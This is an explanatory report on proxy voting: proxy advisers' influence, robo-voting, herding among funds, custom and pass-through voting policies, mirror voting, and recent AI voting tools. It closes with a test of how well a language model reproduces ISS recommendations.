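*Better not to vote than to vote in ignorance* (Gosling, 2020) reviews other studies that give some support for doubting ISS's recommendations. In Iliev and Lowry's earlier work, the funds with the most to gain from research followed ISS's "against" recommendations 22 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the funds with the least to gain. Share prices tended to rise when a proposal the first group supported narrowly passed, and to fall when one narrowly failed. ISS's recommendations had no such relationship with prices. Gosling also describes an unpublished study by Albuquerque, Carter and Gallani in which ISS's objections to pay plans predicted weaker company performance, but only at companies whose financial year doesn't end in December. The other 75 percent of companies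 hold their meetings in the busy season, when ISS relies more on temporary staff. If workload is the reason, ISS's errors are concentrated in the same few months for all its clients.

### Why ISS might have slanted its advice

Matsusaka and Shu explain that funds paid for advice that moved them away from their own informed views because they were also buying a service that cast their votes. ISS charged an average of $69,000 for advice and $161,000 for casting votes, according to records from several public pension funds. A typical fund in their sample owned 0.08 percent of a company, too little for its vote to matter much, but it still had thousands of ballots to submit. It could reasonably choose ISS for the cheap voting service and not worry about the quality of the advice.

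Socially responsible investment funds, which accept somewhat lower returns in exchange for social goals, have more reason to care about voting because it is part of what they sell to investors. Influencing ISS is also an efficient way for them to win votes, because robo-voters, who were 16.5 percent of ISS's clients in this period, follow its recommendations. Matsusaka and Shu suggest that ISS slanted its advice to suit these funds, knowing that most other clients wouldn't object.

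Matsusaka and Shu have some evidence for their explanation. Among funds with neither an adviser nor a download, socially responsible funds were 5 to 8 points more likely than others to support the ten kinds of proposal. ISS's advice usually moved its clients in the direction that socially responsible funds favoured, and Glass Lewis's advice usually moved its clients the other way. But the same pattern would appear if ISS's analysts agreed with socially responsible funds about good governance. The evidence of actual pressure is anecdotal, and Matsusaka and Shu call their explanation a conjecture.

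Theories differ on what a profit-seeking adviser would recommend. In *Market for Proxy Advice*, advisers fit their recommendations to the average investor, so it is hard to see why ISS would cater to funds that cast only 5 percent of the votes. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026) proposes that an adviser gains from recommending the less expected option too often, because this makes the vote closer and shareholders value research more when a vote is close. That could explain ISS's support for lobbying disclosure, which most funds oppose. It doesn't easily explain ISS's support for special meetings, which 70 percent of uninformed funds already favoured. Support rose to 82 percent among ISS's clients, making the vote more lopsided.

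A slant toward social goals could still benefit the public, for instance if it made companies pollute less. But the votes would differ from those the funds would have cast themselves.

### How unbiased advice can make a vote less accurate

Advice can do harm even when nobody slants it, if it replaces research that shareholders would otherwise have done. Malenko and Malenko show how this happens in a model, and the 2016 version includes a worked example with 35 shareholders. The percentages below, which show how often the majority votes correctly, follow from their formulas.

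Each shareholder owns one share, and all of them want the company's value to rise. A proposal, if passed, is equally likely to raise or lower the value of each share by 1, and rejecting it changes nothing. The adviser first sets a fee. Each shareholder then decides whether to do research, buy the adviser's recommendation, or do neither and vote at random. Research costs 0.015 and is right 65 percent of the time, while the recommendation is right 75 percent of the time. A shareholder could pay for both but never would, because the weaker source would not change the vote. Everybody then votes, and the majority decides.

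A shareholder's information matters only if the other 34 votes split evenly. In that case, following a source that is right with probability p earns p − ½ more on average than voting at random. If t is the chance of an even split and c is the cost of research, research pays when

(p − ½) × t > c.

Without the adviser, if nobody else does research, the chance t that the other shareholders' votes split evenly is 13.6 percent. Research is then worth 0.15 × 0.136, or about 0.020, which makes it worthwhile. As more shareholders do research, their votes lean toward the right answer and even splits become rarer. Research stops being worthwhile when t has fallen to 10 percent. At that point each shareholder does research with a probability of 44.5 percent, so about 16 of the 35 do, and the majority makes the right decision about 79 percent of the time.

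If an adviser is added to the model, its recommendation is worth 0.25 × t to a shareholder, compared with 0.15 × t for research. The adviser's most profitable fee is about 0.016, just low enough to stop anyone from doing research. At that fee, shareholders buy the recommendation until t falls to 6.4 percent, where research would be worth less than 0.010 but cost 0.015. About 7 of the 35 shareholders buy it and the others vote at random. The majority is right about 89 percent of the time when the adviser is right and about 11 percent when the adviser is wrong, or about 70 percent overall.

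| Case | Shareholders doing research | Shareholders buying advice | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | About 16 | None | 79% |
| Adviser right 75% of the time | None | About 7 | 70% |
| Adviser always right | None | About 6 | 84% |

Everyone in the second case acts sensibly, but when the buyers make the same mistake, it affects all 35 shareholders. In this example, the adviser improves the vote only if it is right more than 92 percent of the time. Even an adviser who is never wrong raises the majority's accuracy only to 84 percent, because the adviser earns more by selling to a few shareholders at a high fee than by selling to everyone at a low one. If research cost half as much, even a perfectly accurate adviser would not improve the vote.

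In the model, some commonly proposed reforms can make votes worse. Forcing down the adviser's fee helps if no shareholders would do their own research anyway, because more of them then vote with some information. If some still do research, a lower fee draws them away from it and the vote gets worse. Requiring advisers to reveal their accuracy can also backfire. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be useless or to be right 70 percent of the time. Shareholders who don't know which mostly keep doing their own research. If they learn that the figure is 70 percent, they give up their research for advice that isn't good enough to replace it.

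How well the model applies depends on how much of shareholders' own research the advice replaces. As a rough indication, in Matsusaka and Shu's data, funds without an adviser had downloaded the proxy statement for about 10 percent of their votes, compared with about 6 percent for ISS's clients and 5 percent for Glass Lewis's. The gap fits the model, but funds that dislike research are also more likely to buy advice, which could also explain the gap. Funds without advisers cast most of their votes without looking the company up on Edgar, so there may have been little research to replace. The model also treats shareholders' research errors as independent, although much real research starts from the same proxy statement.

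### Three reasons why votes look alike

Two funds may cast the same vote because they want the same thing, because they rely on the same information, or because one expects the other to vote that way. Herding refers only to the third case, in which one fund imitates the other.

The three kinds of agreement would respond differently to a change. If a shared adviser closed down, votes that depended on its advice would diverge, while votes that came from shared preferences would stay the same. An imitator would switch sides if it learned that other funds were about to switch, even if its own information and aims hadn't changed. For principals, shared preferences cause no errors, a shared source passes its errors on to everyone who uses it, and imitation can make an error larger without having caused it.

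### Voters with a shared expert

Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, isolated the effect of a shared source in a laboratory experiment at the University of Edinburgh. Committees of 7 or 15 people voted on whether a blue or a yellow box contained a prize, and all members gained if the majority chose correctly. They voted at the same time and couldn't talk, so nobody could copy another's vote. Each member received a private hint that was right 65 percent of the time. In some sessions, everyone also saw the same public hint, representing an expert's opinion, which was right 70 percent of the time. Each session had 60 rounds, and members saw the correct answer and the vote count after each one.

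If all members voted by their private hints, a committee of 7 would be right 80 percent of the time and a committee of 15 would be right 89 percent of the time. If they all followed the expert, either committee would be right 70 percent of the time. Under the best strategy, a member whose private hint conflicts with the expert's follows the private one 94 percent of the time in the small committee and 97 percent in the large one. This raises accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point over voting by private hints alone, far less than the committees would lose by always following the expert.

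When the hints conflicted, the members followed their private ones far less often than that, 35 percent of the time in committees of 7 and 31 percent in committees of 15. The majority agreed with the expert in 98 percent of the small committees' decisions and in every decision of the large ones. Committees of 15 without an expert did significantly better than those with one. For committees of 7 the difference wasn't significant, partly because some members without an expert voted against their own hints. Members with an expert didn't learn to rely on it less over the 60 rounds.

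Kawamura and Vlaseros also varied the experiment to find out why. When the public hint was right only 60 percent of the time, members mostly followed their private hints, so they were responding to the expert's higher accuracy and not merely to a hint that everyone could see. In a questionnaire with rewards for correct answers, most participants severely underestimated how much a committee gains by combining its members' hints. Those who understood this gain voted with the expert even more often. Voting with the expert needn't be a mistake, because a single member can't change the result when nearly everyone else does the same.

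The hints were free, so the loss came from members ignoring evidence they already had, not from doing less research. This differs from the problem in Malenko and Malenko's model, where shareholders use whatever information they pay for. The researchers deliberately chose an expert who was only slightly better than each member, which makes following the expert harmful. But their formula shows that an expert must be about 92 percent accurate before members of a committee of 7 should always follow, and about 99 percent accurate for a committee of 15.

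### Funds that vote with their peers

Detecting imitation among real funds is harder, because funds that vote against the same director may all have noticed the same problem. Matvos and Ostrovsky (2010), in *Heterogeneity and peer effects in mutual fund proxy voting*, studied 2,058,788 votes that 2,774 mutual funds cast in 13,588 director elections between July 2003 and June 2005. They first showed that funds differ consistently in how often they support management. In the first year, Vanguard's S&P 500 index fund withheld support from 17.2 percent of management's nominees, while Dreyfus's fund, which tracked the same index and so owned nearly the same companies, withheld support from 0.2 percent.

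Matvos and Ostrovsky used these differences to identify imitation. Suppose a fund votes on two equally good directors, one at a company whose other shareholders usually back management and one at a company whose other shareholders often don't. If the fund supports the first director more readily, it is probably responding to how it expects the others to vote, since their habits are not evidence of either director's quality. Matvos and Ostrovsky measured those habits from each fund's votes at other companies in the previous year.

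In the simplest estimate, a 10-point rise in other funds' support makes a fund 6.3 points more likely to vote in favour. Controlling for the characteristics of the company and director reduced this to 3.2 points, and adding ISS's recommendation reduced it to 0.9. A different version of the method gave 7.0, 5.9 and 1.6 points. Much of the apparent imitation thus overlaps with ISS's advice, though how much is unclear because ISS consults large shareholders before making a recommendation. The recommendation may already reflect how they intend to vote, so controlling for it may hide some real imitation.

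A fund has good reasons to vote the way other funds do. If it opposes a company's management, the company can retaliate by withdrawing business, such as the running of its pension plan, or by refusing to meet the fund's analysts. It can't easily do this to a hundred funds at once. *Peer Effects in Proxy Voting Decisions* (2020), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes another motive. Investors who vote the same way are more likely to get the outcome they want, so each gains by taking account of the others' votes.

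When funds imitate one another, anything that changes their votes has a larger effect. Matvos and Ostrovsky give an example in which a director improves enough that each fund, acting alone, would cut its chance of withholding support from 20 to 10 percent. Each fund then expects less opposition from the others and cuts its chance further, to 7.2 percent, then 6.6, and eventually 6.4. The total drop is 13.6 points instead of 10, a multiplier of 1.36. In their fuller model, the median multiplier was about 1.07, but it could exceed 2 for a quarter of directors.

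The main risk in this method is that funds choose which companies to own. If funds that often oppose management tended to hold badly run companies, they would seem to influence one another when they were only reacting to bad directors. Matvos and Ostrovsky found no sign that these funds held worse-performing companies. The votes are also old, from the first two years of public disclosure, and withholding support generally couldn't stop a director from being elected. *Thy Neighbor's Vote* (2023) uses close votes on governance proposals at financial institutions that are themselves listed companies. When such a proposal passed, the institution became more likely to oppose management at the companies it invested in. Neighbouring institutions then did the same, specifically in stocks that the first institution held heavily. A close vote at one institution is unlikely to reveal anything about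 those other companies, so shared information probably doesn't explain why the neighbours followed.

The same feedback may enlarge the effect of a proxy adviser's recommendation. Malenko and Shen's estimate that an ISS objection removes 25 percentage points of support would include this added effect, since they measured the total change in the vote. Some of that drop may have come from funds that didn't trust ISS's judgement but expected other shareholders to follow it.

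## Custom voting policies and investor choice

A proxy adviser's client can write its own voting rules, known as a custom policy, and the adviser applies them to each ballot and fills in the client's votes. These votes go in as automatically as a robo-voter's, but they follow the client's views instead of the adviser's. Fund companies have recently begun to offer individual investors a simpler version, in which each investor chooses one policy from a short list.

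### How far custom votes depart from the benchmark

*Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2024) uses Glass Lewis's records on 25,046 funds and client accounts at 333 institutions, covering votes at more than 31,000 meetings of US companies between 2011 and 2017. About 80 percent of the funds received custom recommendations. Nearly all of these had a policy tailored to them, and only 1.4 percent of the sample used one of Glass Lewis's ready-made policies, such as those for Catholic investors and public pension funds. Funds with custom recommendations tended to be large, and held 90 percent of the shares by value. Similarly, ISS has reported that custom policies applied to about 86 percent of the shares it processed in 2022.

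Some of these policies make only a few adjustments to the benchmark recommendations, which Glass Lewis describes as a low level of customisation, while a high level means the client has its own policy that barely overlaps with them. Hu and colleagues couldn't see the policies, so they inferred the differences from ballots that the voting platform had submitted automatically. The platform usually submits these four days before the meeting, so a ballot submitted that day probably followed the policy exactly.

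| Share of automatic ballots that matched the benchmark on every item | All meetings | Meetings with an environmental or social proposal | Meetings with a governance proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds without a custom policy | 95.4% | About 95% | About 95% |
| All customisers | 74.5% | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Medium and high customisers | 67% | 50.5% | 54% |

The top row would be 100 percent if the method were perfect. The missing 5 percent are mostly ballots that a person happened to submit on the same day. Compared with that row, custom advice differs from the benchmark on about 21 percent of ballots. When the client customises heavily, it differs on nearly half of the ballots that include an environmental or social proposal.

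A ballot here means all the items at one meeting, so one different vote makes the whole ballot count as a departure. If each ballot had ten items and a fund departed from the benchmark on one item in a quarter of its ballots, it would still agree with Glass Lewis on 97.5 percent of items. But the departures are concentrated on the issues where investors disagree most. In a separate check on mutual funds, Hu and colleagues found that when a fund broke with the benchmark at a meeting with an environmental or social proposal, that proposal was among its departures 75 percent of the time.

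On environmental and social proposals, roughly as many customisers were more supportive than Glass Lewis as were less supportive. On pay, directors and other governance questions, most were more lenient toward management than Glass Lewis. Copying the benchmark would therefore have tilted these clients' governance votes against management.

Hu and colleagues checked whether the policies reflected their owners' views by comparing the votes each fund's policy cast automatically with those the fund submitted by hand. Funds whose manual votes leaned toward environmental proposals, for example, generally had policies that leaned the same way. This result is encouraging, but the comparison is weaker than a test of fidelity because it compares average leanings on different ballots.

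### Deciding the rules first and the votes later

Hu and colleagues explain these choices with a model in which a fund makes decisions at two stages. The fund's gain from a proposal is proportional to

X + βY.

X is the proposal's value to every shareholder, Y is a feature that only some shareholders care about, and β is how much a given fund cares about Y. Consider a director who sits on too many boards but has supervised the company's environmental risks well, so that X is −1 and Y is 2. A fund with β of 0.2 should oppose the director, because −1 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.6, while a fund with β of 0.8 should support the director, because −1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6. The benchmark recommendation is based only on an estimate of X, so it is the same for both funds.

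Before annual meeting season, the fund decides whether to pay for a custom policy, which estimates X + βY. During the season, it sees the recommendation on each proposal and either votes as recommended or does its own research, which would give a better estimate of both X and Y. Customising is worthwhile for funds that have views far from the adviser's, hold large stakes, or can spread the cost of writing rules over many companies. The Glass Lewis data fit these predictions. Funds that customised held shares in 51 companies on average, compared with 40 for other funds.

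A custom policy can replace research, because the fund no longer needs to look into the issues the policy covers on every proposal. It can also lead to more research on contested proposals. When the benchmark policy recommends a vote against a director and the fund's own policy recommends a vote in favour, the director's general merits and the fund's particular concerns favour different votes. A small mistake about either could change which vote is right, so checking is more useful. The disagreement alerts the fund to these cases, and clients can set up further alerts on the voting platform. The fund can also spend the time it saves on routine ballots on the difficult ones.

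Hu and colleagues tested this by treating a manually submitted ballot as a sign of attention. Among funds that voted manually less than a tenth of the time, those with custom policies departed from the Glass Lewis benchmark on about 20 percent of ballots, compared with about 5 percent for other funds. The customising funds did this with hardly any effort at the time of the vote. In the few institutions that had both customising and non-customising funds, the customising funds were 14 percentage points less likely to vote manually.

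Customisers did react more strongly to controversy. When Glass Lewis opposed management on an item, their rate of manual voting rose 5 points more than other funds' at the same meeting. The extra rise was 2.2 points when ISS objected, and it was larger for special meetings and meetings involving activist investors. Even among funds with the same overall rate of manual voting, customisers did more of it at contested meetings. Funds that care about voting may be more likely both to customise and to pay attention, so the comparison can't establish that the policies caused the difference.

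Funds with ready-made policies, by contrast, rarely voted manually on more than 5 to 7 percent of ballots, even contested ones, so the policy replaced their attention instead of directing it to contested votes. Their automatic ballots fully matched the benchmark only about half the time.

### Voting differently without reading the ballot

A vote against a proxy adviser's benchmark is not reliable evidence that a fund did its own research, though researchers have often treated it that way. The Glass Lewis records show that a fund with a custom policy can depart from the benchmark at half of the meetings with an environmental proposal without anyone opening those ballots. The robo-voting counts therefore miss funds that vote just as automatically under their own rules. The same problem weakens the fund industry's argument that funds are independent because their votes diverge from ISS's.

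Automatic voting under a custom policy is much less of a problem when a vote is meant to add up preferences, since the fund chose its rules deliberately. It does less to pool information, because custom recommendations apply different rules to research that comes largely from the same firm. If Glass Lewis miscounted a director's board seats, every policy with a limit on board seats would use the wrong number. Because clients' limits differ, fewer votes would change than if everyone followed one recommendation, but the mistaken votes would still all concern the same director.

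Regulators have considered banning pre-filled or automatic ballots. Hu and colleagues warn that this could backfire, because some customisers might give up their policies and go back to the benchmark if they had to submit every ballot by hand. In a later article, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) propose that regulators require advisers to attach "attention flags" to recommendations that involve high stakes, difficult trade-offs or circumstances specific to one company.

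In October 2025 Glass Lewis announced that it would stop issuing benchmark recommendations and provide only customised advice. Its ready-made policies stayed on the market, and Vanguard still offered one to its investors in 2026. About a fifth of the funds in Hu and colleagues' sample relied on the benchmark alone, and clients like these would have to choose something else. If most of them chose the same ready-made policy, it would work much like a benchmark.

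### Letting a fund's investors choose

A custom policy expresses the views of the fund's manager, who is still a delegate of the investors. Under pass-through voting, the investors decide how the fund votes their share of its holdings. BlackRock began offering this to institutional clients in 2022, and Vanguard and State Street opened programmes to individuals in 2023. Institutions can cast their own votes or buy a tailored policy. Individuals usually pick one ready-made policy, which applies to every company in the fund.

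Institutions took up the offer much faster than individuals did. *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) reports that clients with about $700 billion of BlackRock's $3 trillion in eligible assets had chosen to vote for themselves, while Vanguard had invited more than a million individual investors by the end of 2024 and enrolled about 40,000.

Vanguard's programme had 507,000 participants in 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier, and their assets in it rose from 9 billion dollars to 151.3 billion by the end of July (Vanguard, 2026). In March, Vanguard (2026) announced that people who hold its funds through other brokers could also sign up for the programme on ProxyVote.com, a voting website run by Broadridge.

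Much of the growth came from opening the programme to more funds. It now covers about 4 trillion dollars and, according to Vanguard, nearly 22 million investors, so participants make up about 2.3 percent of eligible investors and hold 3.8 percent of eligible assets. Vanguard (2025) put the previous year's eligible assets at 264 billion dollars, which gives a share of 3.4 percent, only slightly lower than in 2026. *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate* (Segal, 2026) reports that the programme had already reached about 1 trillion dollars before the expansion, which would put the share below 1 percent. By any of these figures, the fund's own policy still governs more than 96 percent of eligible assets by default.

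Some participants did not choose their own policy. Nearly 80 retirement plan sponsors, typically employers, selected policies on behalf of more than a million plan members, adding another delegate between those investors and the vote.

The choices of participating investors, weighted by the assets they hold, have shifted from year to year.

| Policy | How it votes | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
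| Company Board-Aligned | As the company's board recommends | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Fund Proxy Policy | By the fund's own rules | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | Against environmental and social proposals unless they directly add revenue | Not offered | Not offered | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | For disclosing and reducing environmental, social and governance risks | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
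| Mirror Voting | In proportion to other shareholders' votes | Not offered | Not offered | 1% | 1% |
| Not Voting | Casts no vote | 2% | 2% | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |

The 28 percent who chose the fund's own policy in 2026 would have had their shares voted the same way if they had done nothing. Vanguard attributes the latest drop in support for the ESG policy mainly to the funds it added, so the fall in support doesn't mean that investors changed their minds. Among investors in its ESG US stock fund, which has been in the programme since 2023, the policy's share rose from 73 to 78 percent.

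The weighted figures don't show the large differences by age and sex. Segal reports that 38.8 percent of participants under 30 chose the ESG policy, compared with 16.2 percent of those aged 62 to 80. Twenty-five percent of women and 15 percent of men chose it.

### How well a short menu represents investors

If shareholder proposals raise five separate issues and each investor has a yes-or-no view on each, there are 32 possible combinations of views, and a menu of five policies can match at most five of them exactly. If the menu had only two policies, one supporting everything and one opposing everything, and views were spread evenly over the 32 combinations, investors who chose the closer policy would agree with it on 69 percent of the issues on average. Real investors' views on different issues tend to go together, and everyone agrees on most routine items, so a menu can do better than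 this. But an investor who wants companies to disclose political spending and also to ignore climate targets may find no suitable policy.

In *How well do voting choice policies represent investor preferences?*, Montagnes, Peskowitz and Sridharan (2025) surveyed investors about management and shareholder proposals, then estimated where the investors and the policies on the early menus stood on several ideological scales. The policies were bunched together on two of these scales, left-right preferences and willingness to impose socially conservative restrictions on managers. Adding one policy that took the position most respondents supported on each proposal could bring investors' votes closer to their views.

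A majority policy would improve fidelity for individuals but could distort the vote total. If only 52 percent of its users supported a proposal, the policy would still cast every user's shares in favour.

Brav, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*, estimated the effect of applying Vanguard participants' choices to all its index funds. Sixteen close votes in 2024 and 2025 would have gone the other way. Two shareholder proposals that Vanguard supported in 2024 would have failed, because participants favoured policies that backed management. In 2025 the change would mostly have helped challengers whom Vanguard opposed.

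Dividing one manager's votes can pass a proposal that would otherwise fail, or defeat one that would otherwise pass. Suppose Vanguard holds 9 percent of a company's votes, and the other shareholders cast 47 percent in favour of a proposal and 44 percent against. If Vanguard votes its whole block against, the proposal fails by 53 to 47. If two fifths of the block goes in favour, the proposal passes with 50.6 percent. Dividing the block could also defeat a proposal that Vanguard supported, if that proposal was one or two points behind among the other shareholders' votes.

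The estimate assumes that investors who haven't made a choice would choose as participants did, which is doubtful when participants are a few percent of the total and choices vary so much with age. Brav and colleagues also warn that a large manager can afford research its investors would never do, but has less reason to pay for it if its voting power shrinks too far. The votes might then go to the proxy advisers who write the menu's policies. Because several fund companies buy policies from the same few advisers, investors in different funds could also end up with the same errors.

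### Standing instructions to vote with the board

Individuals who own shares directly can already vote, but they leave most of their shares unvoted. In 2017 the law professor Jill Fisch proposed that they give a standing instruction for all later ballots, such as to follow ISS, the board or the other shareholders.

*SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) describes the programmes companies have adopted, which only let shareholders sign up to vote with the board. In September 2025 SEC staff told ExxonMobil that they wouldn't object to a plan in which individual shareholders could sign up to vote as its board recommends at every meeting. Goldman Sachs received a similar letter on 28 September 2026 and Tesla the next day. The Tesla letter applies to any company that runs its programme the same way. In October the staff added that companies needn't offer a standing instruction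 to vote against the board, but may, under certain conditions, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. Companies made little use of the programmes in the 2026 season.

Goldman's 2025 vote on 80 million dollars of retention bonuses for its two top executives shows why companies want programs that vote enrolled shares with management. Out of every 100 shares, about 50 supported the bonuses, 25 opposed them and 25 weren't voted, so opposition was about 33 percent of the votes cast. If the owners of 10 of the unvoted shares had enrolled, opposition would have fallen to about 29 percent without anyone changing their mind.

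Fidelity could still be high for those who enrol. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy cite evidence that 76 percent of retail shares are voted entirely with management, and people who sign up to follow the board are likely to agree with it more than most. But when the instruction misrepresents them, the error always favours the board, as with the tilted delegate. Goldman's participants can change their vote on a particular proposal, but that requires them to read the ballot, which the programme is meant to make unnecessary. James McRitchie, an activist investor, called the approved design "blatantly one-sided" and wants instructions that reflect investors' own priorities, such as limits on executive pay.

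Hu, Bishop and Partnoy estimate that 1,439 past votes would have had the opposite outcome if retail shares had followed the board's recommendations by default. The actual programmes cover only shareholders who enrol, so their effect should be much smaller.

### Abstaining and mirror voting

Index funds could also stop taking their own view on how to vote. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, issued in December 2026, allows an adviser and a client with a passive strategy to agree that the adviser won't vote, will only vote "abstain", or will vote only on certain matters. The guidance also allows pass-through and mirror voting (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). All these arrangements require full disclosure and the client's informed consent. When the client is a mutual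 fund, its board can set the terms, so the fund's investors may never be asked what they prefer.

Mirror voting means casting a fund's shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes. When a proposal needs a majority of the votes cast, this gives the same result as staying away. The two differ when a proposal needs a majority of all shares. Suppose index funds hold 25 percent of a company and 60 percent of the other shares support a merger. If the funds stay away, the merger has the support of 45 percent of all shares and fails. If they mirror, it has 60 percent and passes. Atkinson and Macey (2026) argue in *Mirroring the Market* that mirroring isn't neutral, because it lowers the effective threshold and helps meetings reach a quorum, the minimum number of shares that must be represented.

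Hu, Bishop and Partnoy recalculated about 645,000 votes from 2005 to 2025. They report in the June 2026 version of their paper that mirror voting by index funds would have changed only 12 results, none of them a director election. Full abstention by the funds would have changed 1,996 results and left about one meeting in ten without a quorum, according to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Requiring index funds to follow management or a proxy adviser would have changed thousands of results.

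These figures vary with the method. The SEC cites a 17 September version that puts the share of meetings without a quorum at about 3 percent instead of 10. In a revised abstract, Hu, Bishop and Partnoy write that mirroring would have changed fewer than half a percent of outcomes, and possibly far fewer. Half a percent of 645,000 is more than 3,000, so the count of 12 is best read as the result of one method. They still find mirroring the least disruptive of the rules they compared.

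Mirroring magnifies the errors of the voters it copies, even though it adds no judgement of its own. Suppose again that index funds hold 25 percent of a company, and a mistaken ISS objection turns a quarter of the other votes against a pay plan. If the index funds ignored the objection, support would fall by about 19 points. If they mirrored the other votes, it would fall by 25. Mirroring also gives each remaining voter more power, so an activist with 6 percent of the shares effectively controls 8 percent of the vote. *House of Mirrors* (Lund and Talley, 2026) examines how such a rule could change the behaviour of other parties. Recalculating past votes can't capture these changes, because those shareholders voted without expecting anyone to mirror them.

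Mirror voting has high fidelity to the fund's own investors only if they happen to think like the company's other shareholders. Few fund investors seem to want it. In Vanguard's programme, it attracted 1 percent of participating assets in both years it was offered.

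## AI recommendations on corporate votes

In January 2026 J.P. Morgan Asset Management, one of the world's largest fund managers, stopped using proxy advisers for its votes at US companies and turned to its own AI system, Proxy IQ. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* cites a company memo describing J.P. Morgan as the first major investment firm to do so. Funds with custom policies still rely on an adviser's research, but Proxy IQ replaces both the research and the recommendations, using data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. Errors in J.P. Morgan's US votes should therefore now come from its own system and staff rather than from ISS or Glass Lewis.

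### What J.P. Morgan has disclosed

It is unclear how much Proxy IQ decides. Paul Weiss' *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties With ISS and Glass Lewis*, a law firm's memo from the week of the announcement, describes AI tools that research companies and make voting decisions. But J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes a tool that helps the firm's investment teams and 31 stewardship specialists decide how to vote. The firm also plans to have the system submit votes. The report gives no details of the tool's language model, instructions or error rate.

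The firm made the change in two steps. In the 2025 season, it stopped showing its staff the advisers' recommendations. On 1 April 2026, it stopped using outside research and data on US companies, except where a conflict of interest or the law requires it to delegate the vote. Comparing its votes before and after the January announcement would therefore miss the first step.

The report came out before most of the 2026 season's meetings, so its figures stop at 2025, when the firm voted on 100,672 proposals worldwide and opposed management on 10.5 percent of them. The firm's US funds had to disclose their votes for the 2026 season by the end of August. Researchers can use those filings to see whether the funds moved away from ISS. They can't use them to measure Proxy IQ's fidelity, because the filings list only the final votes, not what the system recommended or how often a portfolio manager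 overrode it.

The filings could show whether the system makes J.P. Morgan's funds vote more alike. In 2025 the firm split its vote on 2,198 proposals, 1,769 of them in the Americas. One was the Goldman Sachs pay vote, where some portfolio managers agreed that the bank might lose its chief operating officer and others objected to the chief executive's award. If the managers now start from the same AI summary, such splits may become rarer even though their clients and strategies haven't changed.

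J.P. Morgan's asset manager oversees 4.3 trillion dollars, of which about 1.3 trillion is in its equities category, and generally only shares carry votes. The 7 trillion dollars that press reports often link to Proxy IQ covers all the client assets of J.P. Morgan's asset and wealth management business. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, warns that the firm may be setting itself up as a new gatekeeper. However, a mistake by Proxy IQ affects only one firm's holdings, while a mistake by ISS affects many firms at once. This difference would shrink if other managers built their systems on the same language model.

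*AI and the Fiduciary Test* (Brutian and Beigi, 2026) reports that a few of the world's largest asset managers have announced internal AI voting tools, partly to rely less on outside advisers, but it doesn't name the managers. Brutian and Beigi work for Glass Lewis, which competes with such tools. They argue that a person who merely approves an AI system's output leaves "a record of approval" instead of "a record of judgment". Glass Lewis's own customised advice will also be AI-powered once its benchmark recommendation ends in 2027.

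J.P. Morgan's departure did not end ISS's influence. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that ISS's recommendations were still associated with sharp differences in how shareholders voted. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, describe voting influence as more fragmented, and Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Trends*, see the old voting blocs breaking up. These findings are compatible if fewer investors follow ISS but it remains the largest single influence.

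### The executive order and the SEC

President Trump signed an executive order on proxy advisers in December 2025, a few weeks before J.P. Morgan's announcement. According to ESG Today, the order directed federal agencies to investigate ISS and Glass Lewis for breaches of antitrust, unfair competition and deceptive practices laws. In the order, Trump noted that the two firms have more than 90 percent of the market and accused them of promoting political agendas.

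The order also gave the SEC's chairman a list of questions, which Daly (2026) summarised in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a speech on 8 January. They include whether proxy advisers should have to register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest, and whether managers who use the same adviser could count as a group under the securities laws. That last question could also arise for managers who rely on the same AI model.

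Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, ended a speech on proxy voting with what he called a plug for artificial intelligence. He imagined an AI agent that reads hundreds of proxy statements, compares them with a manager's stated values and recommends votes, "pretty much, for free". He added that managers would have to train such agents and review their output, and that AI should enhance human judgement, not replace it. Daly said the views in the speech were not necessarily the Commission's. The full text is in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*.

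Nearly free research would give funds less reason to copy ISS. By the formula in Iliev and Lowry's study, research on a 100,000 dollar holding earns about 200 dollars, which is too little to pay an analyst but enough to pay for an AI agent. Many more funds could then vote on their own research. But Malenko and Malenko's warning about shared advice replacing separate research applies to a cheap AI source as much as to a proxy adviser.

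Daly also remarked on how much effort it takes managers to override a proxy adviser's recommendations when those serve as their default votes. An AI agent that fills in the ballot creates the same problem. Managers who want to avoid the work can agree with their clients not to vote. Daly noted that SEC guidance has allowed this since August 2019, and the December 2026 supplement covers passive strategies specifically.

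### How well a language model imitates ISS

*Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) reports the largest test of a language model as a proxy adviser. The test used Llama 3.3, a model Meta released in December 2024 that is much weaker than the best models now available. Lee and Souther gave it 5,185 shareholder proposals from US companies' annual meetings between 2009 and 2021, each with the sponsor's supporting statement and the board's argument against it. The model had to answer "For" or "Against" without giving reasons. They ran it on their own computers, with settings that made it always give the same answer to the same text.

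In a second run, the model also received ISS's published guideline for that kind of proposal. ISS had a guideline for 4,566 of the proposals. Further runs changed the instructions, the model or the adviser.

| Test | Agreement with the adviser |
|---|---|
| Llama, proposal and arguments only | 71.7% |
| Llama, with ISS's guideline | 75.0% |
| The same, with orders to apply only the guideline | 76.4% |
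| The same, in the role of a fund manager | 72.2% |
| Llama, proposals for which ISS had no guideline | 42.8% |
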